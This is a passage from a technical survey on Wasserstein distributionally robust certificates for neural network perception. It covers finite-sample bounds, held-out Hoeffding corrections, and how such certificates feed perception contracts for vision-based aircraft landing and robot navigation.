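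A Wasserstein ball around the sample can cover either sampling error or a shift away from the true distribution P0, but to be sure of covering both, its radius must be at least their sum. Suppose the ball allows a root-mean-square displacement of 0.5, and the sample lies 0.3 from P0. The triangle inequality then guarantees only that the ball contains every distribution within 0.2 of P0.

Most published guarantees let the radius shrink to zero as the sample grows. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that the method then guards against overfitting rather than shift. Collecting more images in summer, for example, does not reduce the shift caused by winter fog. They bound the excess loss of a robustly trained model after a shift, using plain distance as the transport cost. One term is proportional to the distance between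 the new distribution and the nearest distribution in the ball, so it falls as the radius grows. A second term, the loss added by caution, rises with the radius. The best radius therefore depends on the size of the shift, which can't be estimated from the sample, so they set the radius using outside information.

### Why the ball has to be so large

The oldest way to deal with sampling error is to make the ball large enough to contain P0 with high probability, as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn did. The necessary size follows from a theorem in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013). For data with d > 4 dimensions and light enough tails, the average squared displacement between n samples and P0 shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/d), up to a constant. The root-mean-square displacement √ρ therefore shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/d),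 and for data spread evenly over a cube it can't shrink faster.

To see why, divide the cube into n equal small cubes, whose sides are proportional to n^(−1/d). Each small cube holds one sample point on average, but by chance about 37% hold none. P0 still assigns each empty cube probability 1/n, which a transport plan has to move in from sample points in other cubes. Much of that probability travels a distance comparable to the side of a small cube. More data reduce this distance only by making the cubes smaller, and when d is large, the sides shrink very slowly as n grows.

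CIFAR-10 images have d = 3,072, so going from one image to 10,000 multiplies n^(−1/d) by about 0.997. Reducing √ρ by 1% takes about 26 trillion times as many images, and halving it takes 2^3072 times as many, a number with 925 digits.

The starting value is also very large. Suppose the pixel values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Two such images are typically 22.6 apart, and even with 10,000 samples, almost every new image is more than 20 from the nearest sample. A ball that contains P0 therefore needs √ρ of about 20 or more. Turning every image plain grey takes a root-mean-square displacement of 16, so the same ball also contains a distribution of plain grey images. By comparison, the Euclidean attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers in the earlier comparisons moved images by 0.5.

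Real photographs vary much less than random noise. In *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, Weed and Bach (2017) derived rates that depend on a different notion of dimension. According to *Minimax Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance* (2018), this dimension often converges to the intrinsic dimension of the data, and empirical measures often converge much faster for small samples than for large ones. If light and weather never changed, a runway image would depend only on the aircraft's three position coordinates and three angles. Halving √ρ would then take 2^6 = 64 times as many images. With 20 intrinsic dimensions, it would take about a million times as many.

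Low dimension doesn't remove the problem either. Fournier and Guillin give a lower bound for data that fall into separate groups, which applies to a camera used on approaches flown half by day and half by night. In a sample of 10,000 independent images, the share of day images differs from one half by about 0.004 on average. If every day image is at a distance of at least 20 from every night image, the transport cost of correcting the imbalance is at least 0.004 × 20² = 1.6, so √ρ must be about 1.3. If changing a label has infinite transport cost, as it usually does, no finite radius is enough.

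### Covering a loss instead of a distribution

For a certificate to hold, the worst average loss over the ball only has to be at least the average loss under P0. This is a much weaker requirement than the ball containing P0.

Suppose each data point has 3,072 independent standard normal coordinates and the loss is the square of the first coordinate. The true average loss is 1. With 10,000 samples, the sample average falls below about 0.967 only 1% of the time. An adversary with √ρ = 0.017 can raise an average of 0.967 to (√0.967 + 0.017)² ≈ 1, which covers the sampling error. The other 3,071 coordinates have no effect on the loss, so it doesn't matter how badly the sample represents them.

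*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) proves a general result of this kind. The steepness of the loss controls both the sampling error and the amount an adversary can gain. A limit on √ρ of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, is therefore enough to cover the sampling error for a whole class of models at once, apart from a remainder of order 1/n. The theorem places conditions on the loss and the data distribution, but it avoids the exponent 1/d. Its radius shrinks with n, so it leaves no margin for deployment shift.

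Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, removed the remainder and allowed a radius that stays fixed as the sample grows. Their proof converts sampling error into radius. Suppose the average surrogate on the sample is too low by an amount e. Then

γρ + (sample average of φ_γ) = γ(ρ − e/γ) + (population average of φ_γ),

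so an error of e in the loss has the same effect as losing e/γ of the radius. The conversion breaks down if the best γ can be close to zero, and much of the proof consists of ruling that out.

By their theorem, if the ball around the sample has radius r², measured in half the squared distance, then with high probability the worst average loss over the ball bounds the average loss under every distribution within r(r − r_n) of the true distribution P0, where r_n is of order 1/√n. For example, if r = 0.2 and r_n = 0.1, a ball of radius 0.04 around the sample gives a bound for distributions within only 0.02 of P0. If r is reduced to 0.1 with the same r_n, the radius around P0 is zero, and the bound covers only P0 itself.

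The radius also has an upper limit, which Azizian and colleagues call the critical radius. Above it, the bound for at least one model in the class equals that model's maximum loss.

Azizian and colleagues assume squared Euclidean cost, a bounded convex data space and twice-differentiable losses, which allows networks with tanh units but not ReLU networks. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) drops the smoothness requirement, so its theorem covers ReLU units and max-pooling. It also allows any continuous transport cost. The theorem requires ρ > α/√n for a constant α, a rate Le and Malick describe as similar to the earlier one. But their ρ is the average cost itself, not its square root, so with squared distance √ρ must be of order n^(−1/4) rather than n^(−1/2). For 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, that is 0.1 instead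 of 0.01.

The constants are the larger obstacle. α depends on a lower bound for the best penalty, which Le and Malick can estimate for linear models but not for deep networks. If we assume a lower bound of 1, a loss between 0 and 1, and 99% confidence, their formula gives α ≈ 199 even without the part that reflects the size of the model class. A radius of 0.01 then requires about 400 million examples. Both theorems also assume finite costs, which rules out the usual infinite cost for changing labels. In auditing, *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) nevertheless bases its finite-sample guarantee for fairness under shift on Le and Malick's results.

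### Covering every network at once

Sinha and colleagues leave the radius unchanged and add an error term to the certificate. With high probability, their bound holds simultaneously for every setting of the weights, every radius and every penalty. One can therefore compute it on the training data, even though the weights were fitted to that data.

The error term depends on a covering number, which is the number of reference networks needed for every network in the class to have nearly the same loss as one of them on every possible input. For a network with p weights in a bounded region, this term grows like √(p/n). A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so √(p/n) is about 15, before multiplying by constants for the size of the loss and its sensitivity to the weights. The bound is uninformative if the error term exceeds the maximum loss. Sinha and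 colleagues warn that these bounds may be too large for security-critical applications. They suggest evaluating the certificate on test examples instead, but this does not account for sampling error.

### One trained network and fresh test data

For a network that is already trained, there is no need to cover the whole class. A standard inequality supplies the missing error term.

Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and M, and fix γ before looking at the test data. The surrogate φ_γ(z0) then can't exceed M either. It is at least 0, because the adversary can leave z0 where it is and collect ℓ(z0) ≥ 0. The surrogates of n independent test examples are therefore independent random numbers between 0 and M, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

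probability that (population average of φ_γ) ≥ (test average of φ_γ) + t ≤ exp(−2nt²/M²).

Setting the right side to δ and solving for t gives t = M√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). Combining this with the duality bound around P0, we get, with probability at least 1 − δ,

worst average loss within ρ of P0 ≤ γρ + (test average of φ_γ) + M√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For n = 10,000 and 99% confidence, the last term is M√(4.605/20,000) ≈ 0.015M. The table gives other values.

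| Test examples | 99% confidence | 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.048M | 0.083M |
| 10,000 | 0.015M | 0.026M |
| 100,000 | 0.005M | 0.008M |

Neither the number of pixels nor the number of weights appears in the bound. Higher confidence requires little extra data, but one more decimal place of precision requires a hundred times as much data. The term γρ accounts for deployment shift, and the last term accounts for sampling error. The entire radius remains available for shift, and the cost of changing labels can be infinite, because the argument never requires a ball around the sample to contain P0.

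The added term can still matter when ρ is small. With M = 10 and γ = 30, it is about 0.15. Dividing by γ shows that this is equivalent to adding 0.005 to the radius, which is half of ρ if ρ is 0.01.

Cross-entropy has no fixed maximum, so one has to cap it at some M. A low M gives a small error term, but the capped loss no longer distinguishes bad errors from terrible ones. The 0–1 loss already has a maximum of M = 1, so it needs no cap.

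### What invalidates the bound

Hoeffding's inequality applies to one average chosen in advance. If an engineer tries 20 penalties on the test set and reports the lowest certificate, the selection favours penalties whose surrogates happen to be low on this sample. Dividing the permitted failure probability δ by 20 corrects for this. At 99% confidence and n = 10,000, the Hoeffding term rises from 0.015M to 0.019M, and all 20 certificate lines then hold simultaneously, so the engineer can use the lowest one at each radius. The same correction applies to choosing among several trained networks. Alternatively, the engineer can choose γ on separate data. The radius ρ can be chosen afterwards without a correction, because a single γ gives a valid line for every radius.

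Video causes a more serious problem because consecutive frames of a landing are nearly identical, so 10,000 frames from 100 landings contain far less information than 10,000 independent images. A safe approach is to average the surrogates within each landing and treat the averages as the data. The averages still lie between 0 and M, but n is now 100 and the error term is ten times as large, at 0.15M. Even this assumes that the landings are independent, which is doubtful if they all took place in the same week of clear weather. Fournier and Guillin extend their convergence rates to Markov chains and other sequences whose dependence fades, but using these results requires knowing how fast the dependence fades.

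More test data can't correct the error from an inexact inner maximisation, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of an average that is too low. Replacing each surrogate with a proved upper bound, capped at M, keeps the inequality valid as long as the rule for computing the bound doesn't depend on the other test examples.

### Moving and reweighting examples

Two papers from 2026 extend the statistical theory of adversarial training. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, compare the lowest robust loss attainable on a sample with the lowest attainable on the population. They show that the sample value exceeds the population value by more than 2D_n + ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²/M²), where D_n measures the complexity of the model class, and that the same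 bound holds in the other direction. A network that minimises the robust loss on the sample is also nearly optimal for the population.

Birrell and Shen's transport costs include the hard limit of pointwise training and softer versions like those of Bui and colleagues, in which the penalty rises for moves beyond a distance δ. The error doesn't depend on the radius, whereas one earlier bound for a fixed radius became very large when the radius was small. They assume independent examples, a bounded loss that is Lipschitz in the input, and finite covering numbers. For a large network, D_n therefore has the same weakness as the term of Sinha and colleagues.

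The more novel part lets the adversary reweight examples as well as move them. Birrell and Shen measure the distance from P0 to P by finding an intermediate distribution Q that minimises the f-divergence from P0 to Q plus the transport cost from Q to P. Label frequencies can therefore change even when changing an individual example's label has infinite transport cost. For example, reweighting the data to raise the share of pedestrian images from 10% to 11% gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only about 0.0005, and no image needs a wrong label.

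Their theorem for this case applies only to classification. Every class must have positive probability, and the transport cost between any two images with the same label must be finite, which excludes the hard limit.

The held-out argument also works for the Kullback–Leibler version. Its dual replaces the average of φ_γ with γ log E[exp(φ_γ/γ)], and for a fixed γ the exponential lies between 1 and exp(M/γ). With M = 10, γ = 30 and 10,000 examples, applying Hoeffding's inequality to the exponential adds at most 0.18 to the certificate at 99% confidence, compared with 0.15 without reweighting. With γ = 1 it could add up to 5.8, more than half the maximum loss. A strong reweighting adversary can put most of its weight on a few rare images, whose contribution is hard to estimate from a sample.

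### Central limit theorems for adversarial training

A central limit theorem describes the random error of an estimate rather than only bounding it. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, prove such theorems for the lowest penalised adversarial risk that any classifier can achieve. Their loss is one minus the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class. When this lowest risk is computed on a sample of n points, the difference between it and its own expected value, multiplied by √n, approaches a normal distribution as n grows.

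That expected value tends to be lower than the population risk because the best classifier for a sample fits chance features of that sample. The theorem doesn't say how much lower. Kim and Kwon obtain a version of the theorem centred on the population value only after adding random noise to the images, which changes the risk they are estimating. Both versions require the dual problem to have a unique solution. They prove uniqueness for two classes whose data have densities and connected supports, apart from a degenerate case.

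The transport cost must be strictly convex and grow faster than distance, as squared distance does. If there is instead a hard limit on how far each point can move, an arbitrarily small change in the data can halve the risk, as Kim and Kwon show with three points. Their example has one class at each of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the adversary can move each point by up to 1, measured as the sum of the changes in the two coordinates. It can move all three to the origin, where the best classifier can only guess and is wrong two thirds of the time. If the third point starts even slightly farther out, it can no longer meet the others, and the error rate drops to one third.

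These theorems don't give a confidence interval for a particular neural network, because they optimise over every possible classifier. Optimising so broadly also brings back the curse of dimensionality. Kim and Kwon bound how much worse a classifier learned from n samples is than the best one, and in d ≥ 3 dimensions their bound shrinks only like n^(−1/d). The exponent is better if the data have low intrinsic dimension.

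For one trained network and a fixed γ, the central limit theorem is enough to estimate the error term. At 99% confidence, it is about 2.33s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the surrogates. With s = 0.1M and 10,000 independent examples, that is 0.0023M, less than a sixth of Hoeffding's term. But this approximation fails in the case a safety engineer worries about most, when the test set happens to contain none of the rare images with very large surrogates. Both the average and the estimate of s are then too low.

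## Writing the certificate into a perception contract

A perception contract needs a limit on how often the output leaves its permitted set, but most certificates limit an average loss. The landing study by Li and colleagues obtained the first kind of limit by sampling, so it is a good example for showing what a Wasserstein ball would add.

### What the landing study measured

Li and colleagues varied the ambient light and the angle of the sun in a flight simulator. Their algorithm builds the contract and a set of acceptable lighting conditions together.

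1. Sample aircraft states and lighting conditions, and run the perception pipeline on the resulting images.
2. Fit the centre of the permitted set M(s) by regression, then fit its radius so that a chosen share of the outputs falls inside.
3. Compute every state the aircraft could reach if each output could lie anywhere in its permitted set.
4. If some of these states lie outside the safe boxes, split the starting region into smaller parts, drop the lighting conditions with the largest errors, and repeat.

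They aimed for 90% conformance with 99.9% confidence and allowed a gap of one percentage point between the sample and true conformance rates. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 34,500 samples for this, which they rounded up to 40,000. After 12 rounds, 92.4% of the outputs fell inside their permitted sets, and the reachable states fitted inside the safe boxes. The algorithm had dropped most dim conditions, along with a patch of nearly normal light in which sun glare hid the runway.

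They then simulated 30 landings under the remaining conditions, and all 30 stayed inside the safe boxes. Of roughly 30,000 outputs, 29,590 (98.6%) conformed. One landing left the computed reachable set, which could not have happened if every output had conformed. The conditions that the algorithm had dropped were dangerous, since eight of ten landings under them left the safe boxes.

The 92.4% figure is weaker than it looks because the published algorithm uses the same samples to fit the contract and to measure its conformance, while Hoeffding's inequality requires a contract fixed in advance. The simulated landings provide fresh data, but from only 30 independent flights.

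The gap between 92.4% and 98.6% also shows how much conformance depends on the sampling distribution. Both measurements used the same network, contract and range of lighting, but the landings passed through a different mix of states. In a second study, of a drone flying through gates, conformance was 72.4% on the original samples and 93.6% in flight. Conformance happened to rise in both studies. Li and colleagues claim their guarantee only for the distribution they sampled, so it wouldn't cover a change that lowered conformance.

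### Where the ball enters

A Wasserstein ball replaces the single sampling distribution D with all distributions near it. The contract then requires

sup over P with W_c(P, D) ≤ ρ of P(output outside M(s)) ≤ α,

where α is the highest acceptable violation rate. Before anyone can compute the left side, the contract has to specify what the adversary may move.

| What moves | Finding the nearest violation | What the ball leaves out |
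|---|---|---|
| The pixels of each image | A search or proof through the network for every image | Any change in the aircraft's true position |
| The aircraft's state and the lighting | A search through a few simulator settings | Anything the simulator does not model |
| The output of the pipeline | Subtracting the error from the permitted radius | Which changes in the images would cause such errors |

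Perturbing the pixels gives the certificate from the earlier sections. If we instead perturb the state and the lighting together, each image always matches its label, because the simulator renders a new image for each new position.

Moving the outputs makes the calculation easiest. For a permitted set with flat faces, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn express the worst-case violation probability as a finite optimisation problem. Their guarantee allows the permitted set to depend on the sample, which would fix the landing study's double use of data. But it requires a ball large enough to contain the true distribution. The landing system has eleven dimensions, six state variables and five outputs, so increasing the sample size from one to 40,000 would reduce the required root-mean-square displacement only to about 38% of its starting value.

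### From a mean error to a violation rate

A certificate for squared error also limits how often the error can violate the contract. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean B exceeds a threshold t with probability at most B/t. Suppose the certified mean squared position error is 0.04 m² and the contract permits errors of up to 1 m. At most 4% of errors can exceed 1 m, under every distribution in the ball. If the contract permits 2 m, the limit is 1%. If it permits only 0.2 m, the limit is 100%, which is useless.

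The permitted radius usually varies with the state, since an aircraft far from the runway can tolerate a larger error. One can then certify the mean of (error / permitted radius)². An output violates the contract exactly when this squared ratio exceeds 1, so the certified mean is an upper bound on the violation rate.

This conversion uses squared error, which is smooth enough for gradient ascent, but the resulting bound can be very loose. If the errors along one axis were normal with mean zero and mean square 0.04 m², only about one in 1.7 million would exceed 1 m. Markov's inequality gives a bound of 4%, because the certificate doesn't rule out a distribution in which 4% of the errors are just over 1 m and the rest are zero.

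### From a radius to a violation rate

The direct route is to certify the violation rate itself. With A as the set of violations and c(Z, A) as the cost of the cheapest move from Z into A, the duality theorem of Zhang and colleagues gives

worst violation rate = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_D[max(0, 1 − γ c(Z, A))] }.

Suppose 1% of the images violate the contract and the other 99% lie at distance 1 from the nearest violation. The cost is squared distance and √ρ is 0.5, so ρ is 0.25. For γ up to 1, the expression equals

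0.25γ + 0.01 + 0.99(1 − γ) = 1 − 0.74γ,

which falls to 0.26 at γ = 1. For larger γ it equals 0.25γ + 0.01, which rises. The worst violation rate is therefore 26%.

A pointwise attack of size 0.5 adds no violations because it moves every image only halfway. The distributional adversary moves one quarter of the probability the full distance and leaves the rest in place. Its average cost is 0.25 × 1² = 0.25, exactly the budget. The table gives the violation rates for other sizes.

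| Root-mean-square displacement √ρ | Pointwise attack of the same size | Wasserstein ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 1.01% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 82% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

A simple bound explains the last column. Call m the margin, and let q be the share of images that violate the contract or lie closer than m to a violation. Setting γ = 1/m² in the formula gives

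worst violation rate ≤ q + ρ/m².

The second term also comes from Markov's inequality. Applied to the transport cost, the inequality limits the probability that can move a distance m or more to ρ/m².

For a finite sample, the adversary again moves the samples closest to the unsafe set first, as *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2018) describes. *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2022) gives the matching test. With N samples, a violation limit ε holds over the whole ball if and only if the sum of the εN smallest distances to the unsafe set, divided by N, exceeds the radius.

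Both works use plain distance as the cost. If the cost is squared distance, one adds up the squared distances instead. For example, suppose that ten of 1,000 images violate the contract and the other 990 lie at distance 1 from a violation. For a limit of 5%, the 50 smallest squared distances add up to 40, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.04. The contract therefore meets the limit for any √ρ below 0.2.

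When the adversary moves pixels, each distance again needs a proved lower bound, because an attack may miss the nearest violation.

### A hundred frames in a row

A landing fails to conform if any one of its frames does. By the union bound, the probability of at least one violation is at most the sum of the per-frame probabilities, however the frames depend on one another. Keeping the average violation rate per frame below 0.01% therefore keeps the probability of any violation in 100 frames below 1%.

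The permitted shift is then very small. Suppose no image violates the contract under the reference distribution, and every image is at least m from a violation. The worst-case violation rate per frame is ρ/m², which stays at or below 0.0001 only if √ρ is at most 1% of the margin m. Landings in the study by Li and colleagues produce about 1,000 frames each, which lowers that limit to about 0.3%. Deriving the bound from the mean error is just as demanding, since for 100 frames the certified root-mean-square error could be at most 1% of the permitted error.

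The union bound can be far too pessimistic because violations tend to come in runs. If one landing in 100 takes place in fog and every frame of it fails, 1% of frames and 1% of landings contain a violation. If the same number of violations were spread across all the landings, every landing would contain at least one. The average over frames is the same in both cases, so the bound has to cover the second.

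Low rates also require a lot of evidence. Showing with 99% confidence that the violation rate is at most 0.0001 takes about 46,000 independent frames without a single violation, and this leaves no room for shift. If half of the 0.0001 goes to sampling error and half to shift, it takes about 92,000 independent frames, all at least m from a violation, and √ρ can be at most 0.7% of m. Frames from the same landing are not independent, so in the worst case each frame must come from a different landing.

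### One bad frame ends the proof

The step-by-step safety proof requires every output to conform. After a single output outside M(s), the next state may lie outside the computed reachable set, and the proof then does not apply to any later step, even if every later output conforms.

High conformance therefore doesn't give a slightly weaker version of the same theorem. If the last ten of 1,000 frames all fail, when the aircraft is just above the runway, conformance is still 99%.

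The aircraft can still land safely when the proof's assumptions fail. The 30 simulated landings contained about 410 non-conforming outputs, an average of 14 per landing, but only one landing left the reachable set. The reachable set allows for the worst permitted output at every step, and real errors rarely combine that badly. This is encouraging evidence about the controller, but it comes from 30 simulated flights and doesn't replace the missing proof.

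A stronger correctness condition could close part of the gap. Suppose engineers prove that the aircraft stays safe even if any nine of the 100 outputs in a landing are arbitrary. A landing is then at risk only if it contains at least ten violations. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most 100p/10, where p is the violation rate per frame. A 1% limit per landing therefore allows p = 0.001 instead of 0.0001, and √ρ can be about 3% of the margin. The proof would be much harder because all nine bad outputs could come in a row.

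### The controller chooses the images

Even a perfect estimate of conformance can become wrong as soon as someone uses it. Suppose engineers drive a robot with one perception system, record its errors and use them to correct the system. The corrected system makes the robot take different routes, so it sees obstacles from new positions and the recorded errors no longer represent the errors it makes. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) call this closed-loop distribution shift in *Perceive With Confidence*.

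They solve this by making the correction independent of the route. They placed chairs at random in 400 simulated rooms and chose 2,000 positions from which the robot might look. For each room, they found how far the predicted boxes around the chairs had to grow to contain the real chairs from every position. Then they used conformal prediction, a method that turns a ranked list of past errors into a bound on the next one, to choose an enlargement sufficient for at least 85% of new rooms. This route-independent method enlarged the boxes by 0.73 m, while a comparison method that averaged over positions as well as rooms enlarged them by only 0.02 m.

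Dixit and colleagues tested both methods on a four-legged robot in 30 real arrangements of chairs. With the route-independent correction, 27 of the 30 trials (90%) were safe. With the averaged correction, the robot mistook part of an obstacle for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. The difference between the methods is convincing, but the 90% result is compatible with a true safety rate from about 73% to 98%, so the experiment alone doesn't confirm the 85% target.

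Dixit and colleagues isolated the planner's effect in a simulation by making its weight on the remaining distance to the goal ten times as large. The share of trials with a missed obstacle rose from 54% to 64% with the averaged correction, and from 0% to 2% with the route-independent one, well within the permitted 15%. But collisions with the averaged correction fell from 14% to 2%. Conformance and safety can thus move in opposite directions, so a contract that reports only one of them may mislead.

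For a landing camera, the label is the true state of the aircraft, and an infinite label cost means that every distribution in the ball has the same mix of labels. A new controller that flies slightly lower changes that mix, so it produces a distribution outside the ball, whatever the radius.

### Contracts that depend on the state

Perception errors often vary more with the state than with time. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) use this to avoid a union bound over frames. They divide the state space into regions and record each trajectory's largest perception error in each region. For each region i, conformal prediction then gives an error bound that holds for the entire time a new trajectory spends there, except with probability α_i. A union bound over the regions limits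 the total failure probability to the sum of the α_i.

The gain comes from having fewer regions than frames. Splitting a total α of 1% evenly over 100 frames leaves 0.01% for each, and conformal prediction needs at least 9,999 trajectories to give a finite bound at that level. Five regions get 0.2% each, which requires only 499 trajectories. A genetic algorithm chooses the region boundaries and how to divide the total α among the regions. It favours tight bounds in regions the system visits often or early, because early errors grow during the reachability calculation.

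Geng and colleagues applied the method to a simulated car climbing a hill and to a small racing car with a laser scanner. In both cases it gave much smaller reachable sets than a method whose error bounds vary with time. Because their result covers a whole trajectory with high probability, they can combine it with a worst-case safety proof, which a per-frame conformance rate doesn't allow.

The guarantee still depends on the controller. Geng and colleagues collect their trajectories with the controller they want to verify, and a different controller might spend more time in the difficult part of a region. Only a bound that holds for every state, like the one over all positions in a room, removes this dependence. Such a bound requires either a proof or a dense set of test positions, and it makes the permitted sets larger.

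Either version can use a Wasserstein ball. If each region has its own ball, the images within a region may shift within that ball, and the controller may change how often it visits each region. The violation rate per frame is at most the highest certified rate of any region. This assumes that the mix of states inside each region stays the same, so smaller regions make the guarantee more credible but leave less data for each.

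### Balls over whole landings

Another remedy is to treat a complete landing as one data point. Showing with 99% confidence that at most 1% of landings contain a violation takes 459 independent landings without one, before allowing for any shift. The single-frame calculation required 46,000 independent frames.

The choice of what the adversary can change matters even more here. If it changes one image, the controller reacts, the aircraft moves and all later images should change too. It makes more sense to change only what enters the loop from outside, such as the starting position, the lighting and the wind, and then rerun the simulation. The simulation produces the new states, so the ball now includes closed-loop shift.

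Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, use a ball of this kind. Each data point is the full sequence of disturbances in one run. Their method learns a probability distribution over controllers instead of a single one. With high probability over the sampled runs, it guarantees

worst average cost ≤ average cost on the sample + ρL + complexity term.

ρ limits the average plain distance between sequences, and L measures how strongly the loop amplifies a disturbance. The last term grows with the distance between the learned distribution and one chosen before seeing the data. Since L depends on the controller, training can reduce it and so strengthen the guarantee.

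In the test, a linear system with two state variables ran for ten steps. The disturbance sequences had a typical length of about 0.09, and the radius was 0.08, so the permitted shift was almost as large as the disturbances. Herceg and Antunes then shifted the mean of the disturbances within the radius. The ordinary bound, without the term ρL, was below the true cost for every sample size they tried, while the robust bound held. The robustly trained controllers also had a lower cost under the shift.

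Extending this result to a landing camera would be a large step. The proof of L's value relies on the system being linear, and the example contains no images or neural network. The theorem also bounds an average cost, so writing a contract would still require converting that bound into one on the probability of failure.

Whole-landing balls must also be small when failures have to be rare. Suppose the adversary can move individual frames, a landing's displacement is the square root of the summed squares of its frame displacements, and moving one frame a distance m is enough to cause a violation. A 1% limit on violations then allows a root-mean-square displacement of 0.1m per landing, or 0.01m per frame over 100 frames, the same as the union bound gave. The permitted shift grows only if failure takes several bad frames. If it takes k, the distance to failure is √k times as large.

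### Correcting errors at run time

A system can also respond to doubtful outputs during operation. In the method of Miao and colleagues, a network estimates a set of true states that could have produced the current output. The controller acts as if the most dangerous state in that set were the true one. The system is provably safe if the set always contains the true state and certain assumptions about the controller and the measure of danger hold.

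The simulated car had to follow its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. Without correction, the car was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies. Correction made 33 (73%) of the other 45 safe and lengthened the journeys by 2.8% on average. In the remaining 12, the estimated set failed to contain the true state at some point. On separate test data, it contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

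The number of failures varied by controller. Correction rescued all 15 unsafe scenarios with one steering method, 12 with a second, and only six with the third, even though the perception networks and the correction were the same throughout. The most likely explanation is that the third controller led the car into states where the estimated sets were less reliable, another instance of closed-loop shift.

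Sun and colleagues used their inverse contract in a similar way to land a real quadcopter. On test data, the set missed the true value less than 0.2% of the time. Their camera takes 60 images a second, so 0.2% would mean a miss about every eight seconds. The quadcopter still landed safely with the contract and failed without it. As in the runway study, the controller evidently tolerated occasional misses that would invalidate a proof.

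*ATOM-CBF* (2025) describes a safety margin that widens when the perception network becomes uncertain about unfamiliar images. It provides experimental evidence rather than a guarantee, but it doesn't need a limit on the shift in advance, whereas a Wasserstein certificate requires someone to specify that limit, ρ. The two approaches work best together, with the certificate covering the stated ball and a run-time monitor checking for signs that conditions have left it. The monitor can miss such signs, so its error rate belongs in the safety case.

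### A model clause

A contract clause should separate what it assumes from what it guarantees. *ScenicProver* (2025) does this for systems with learned components. Each contract consists of an assumption and a guarantee about a complete run, and the probability that a run satisfies "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee". A run that breaks the assumption satisfies this automatically. Every landing in fog therefore satisfies a clause that assumes clear weather, so the number of such landings has to be reported separately.

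The table below uses invented numbers to fill in a clause for a simulated landing system. Six starting values and two lighting values determine a landing, so the ball contains distributions over these eight values. One unit of distance corresponds to a change of 0.1 in light intensity, and the other values are scaled similarly.

Suppose 1,000 independent test landings all lie at least one unit from a violation. Then, with 99% confidence, at most 0.46% of landings under the reference distribution lie closer than one unit. A root-mean-square shift of 0.07 units adds at most 0.07² = 0.49%, so at most 0.95% of landings after the shift are violations. A single test landing without a proved margin would raise the 0.46% to 0.66% and the total above 1%. The permitted shift is small, equivalent to a root-mean-square change of 0.007 in light intensity if nothing else changes.

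| The clause must state | Example |
|---|---|
| Components | Version numbers of the network, geometric solver, controller and aircraft model. A change to any of them ends the guarantee. |
| Proved region | The starting states and lighting conditions for which engineers have proved correctness. |
| Permitted outputs | The map M(s), in metres and degrees, fixed before the test landings. |
| Reference distribution | 1,000 independent simulated landings, with the rules for drawing starting states and lighting. |
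| Violation | Any output outside M(s) during the landing, or a start outside the proved region. |
| What may shift | Starting state and lighting. Fog, dirt on the lens and new runway markings are excluded. |
| Transport cost | Squared distance in the stated units, averaged over landings. |
| Radius | ρ = 0.0049, or 0.07 units root-mean-square, with the data or judgement behind this choice. |
| Proof of the margins | For each test landing, a proof that no violation lies within one unit. A landing without a proof counts as too close. |
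| Guarantee | At most 1% of landings contain a violation, under every distribution in the ball. |
| Confidence | 99% over the draw of the test landings, for one radius and one contract chosen beforehand. |
| Link to safety | A landing without a violation stays in the safe boxes. After a violation, the clause promises nothing. |
| Monitoring | The signals that show a departure from these conditions, the monitor's error rate, and the height below which the aircraft can no longer break off the landing. |

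## How worst-case distributions differ from natural shift

A certificate for a Wasserstein ball covers every distribution inside the ball, including any natural shift that is close enough. Its practical value depends on how far new weather, places and cameras shift the data, and on how closely the shifted data resemble the worst-case distribution, which determines the bound.

### Where the adversary spends its budget

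When the transport cost is squared Euclidean distance, the worst-case distribution moves each image in the direction of the loss gradient at its final position. Moving the image slightly further would raise its loss by γ per unit of added transport cost. This rate is the same for every image that moves, so shifting a little of the budget from one image to another would not increase the average loss.

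Suppose a sample consists of two images whose losses rise linearly with the distance moved, with slopes of 3 and 1. In the worst case, the image with slope 3 moves three times as far as the other and accounts for nine tenths of the budget. With √ρ = 0.5, the moves are 0.67 and 0.22, and the average loss rises by 1.12. If both images moved by 0.5, it would rise by 1.

The adversary's step also depends on the curvature of the loss. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) show in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* that this step is close to a regularised Newton step when γ is large. If the cost is half the squared distance, the step in a direction where the loss has slope g and curvature h is g/(γ − h). In the running example, with loss z² and γ = 12 in this convention, the step from z0 is 2z0/(12 − 2) = 0.2z0, which is the exact answer. With the same γ, the step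 in a direction with curvature 10 would be six times as long as in an equally steep direction with no curvature.

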